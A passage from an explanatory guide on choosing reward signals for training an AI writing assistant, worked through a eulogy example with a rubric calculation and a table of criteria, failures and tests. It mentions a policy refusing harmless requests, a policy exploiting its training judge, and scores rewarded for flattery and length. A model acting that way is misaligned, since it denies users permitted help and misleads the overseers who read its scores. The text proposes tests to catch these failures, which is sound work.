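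**Appropriateness.** A rubric suits this criterion because the requirements are few and easy to state. Suppose it has one essential item, that the eulogy leaves out the drinking. Three important items are that it addresses the mourners, is easy to read aloud and ends with a farewell. Two optional items are that it has a light moment and mentions the family. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the total is

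1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.7.

Draft A mentions the drinking but meets every other item, so it scores 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. Draft B leaves the drinking out but misses two important items, so it scores 2.3/3.7, or 0.62. Draft A scores higher even though it would embarrass the family. The developer should make the essential item a condition that every draft must meet, so that meeting other items can't make up for failing it.

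Readers should judge prose by comparing drafts that have passed the first three checks. One draft may say that he "touched many lives", and another that regular passengers knew to expect a tomato in August. The second is better written, but the tomatoes on the bus are invented, so the fact check should already have removed that draft. If readers compared the drafts before that check, they would teach the reward model to prefer invented details. A fairer comparison is between two drafts that use only the balcony, the bus and the swimming lessons.

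Only the user can judge whether the eulogy fits her family. A stranger can't know whether her father would have hated a solemn speech, or whether the swimming story belongs to her or to her sister. The assistant can ask about tone before writing and then offer two different drafts. Few people ask for enough eulogies to fit personal weights for this task from their choices. Her answer should decide this eulogy, but it is weak evidence of what the next grieving user will want.

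When the assistant is in use, these signals can work in sequence. Suppose it writes 16 drafts. Eleven have the right length, eight of those contain no invented facts, and six of those eight meet the essential item. A reward model trained on readers' comparisons ranks the six, and the user sees the two highest-ranked drafts that differ in tone.

Strict conditions are less suitable for training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested merging all the items into one condition. About two thirds of the groups of sampled responses then received identical rewards, so the policy could learn nothing from those groups. A developer can give partial credit during training and apply the strict conditions when choosing which response to show the user.

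### A starting signal for each criterion

Whichever signal a developer starts with, a second judge should check the results throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. If the gap between the two scores grows, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

The tests in the last column cover failures that a single overall score can hide.

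| Criterion | Signal to start with | Main failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | A program | Padded or garbled text passes | Have people read a sample of the responses that pass |
| Facts supplied by the user | Checking each claim against the prompt | The response leaves facts out, or lists them without using them | Count the facts used, and see whether adding a bare list raises the score |
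| Facts about the world | A known answer or a source | The judge misses confident errors | Change one fact in a correct response, then vary the tone |
| Helpfulness | Comparisons by people who have the problem | Length, lists and flattery raise the score | Train a policy and measure these features in its responses |
| Safety | Written rules, scored separately | The model refuses harmless requests | Collect borderline requests from real users and count refusals |
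| Appropriateness | A rubric with conditions that a response must meet | Easy items make up for a serious fault | Add the serious fault to a good response and check that the score collapses |
| Quality of prose | Comparisons by the intended readers | Every text comes out alike | Compare the variety of 50 responses before and after training |
| Fit to the person | The user's own choice | The score reflects general quality or flattery | Predict the user's choices with another user's weights |
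| Qualities nobody listed | Comparisons without a rubric | The reason for a choice stays hidden | Ask raters to explain a sample of their choices |
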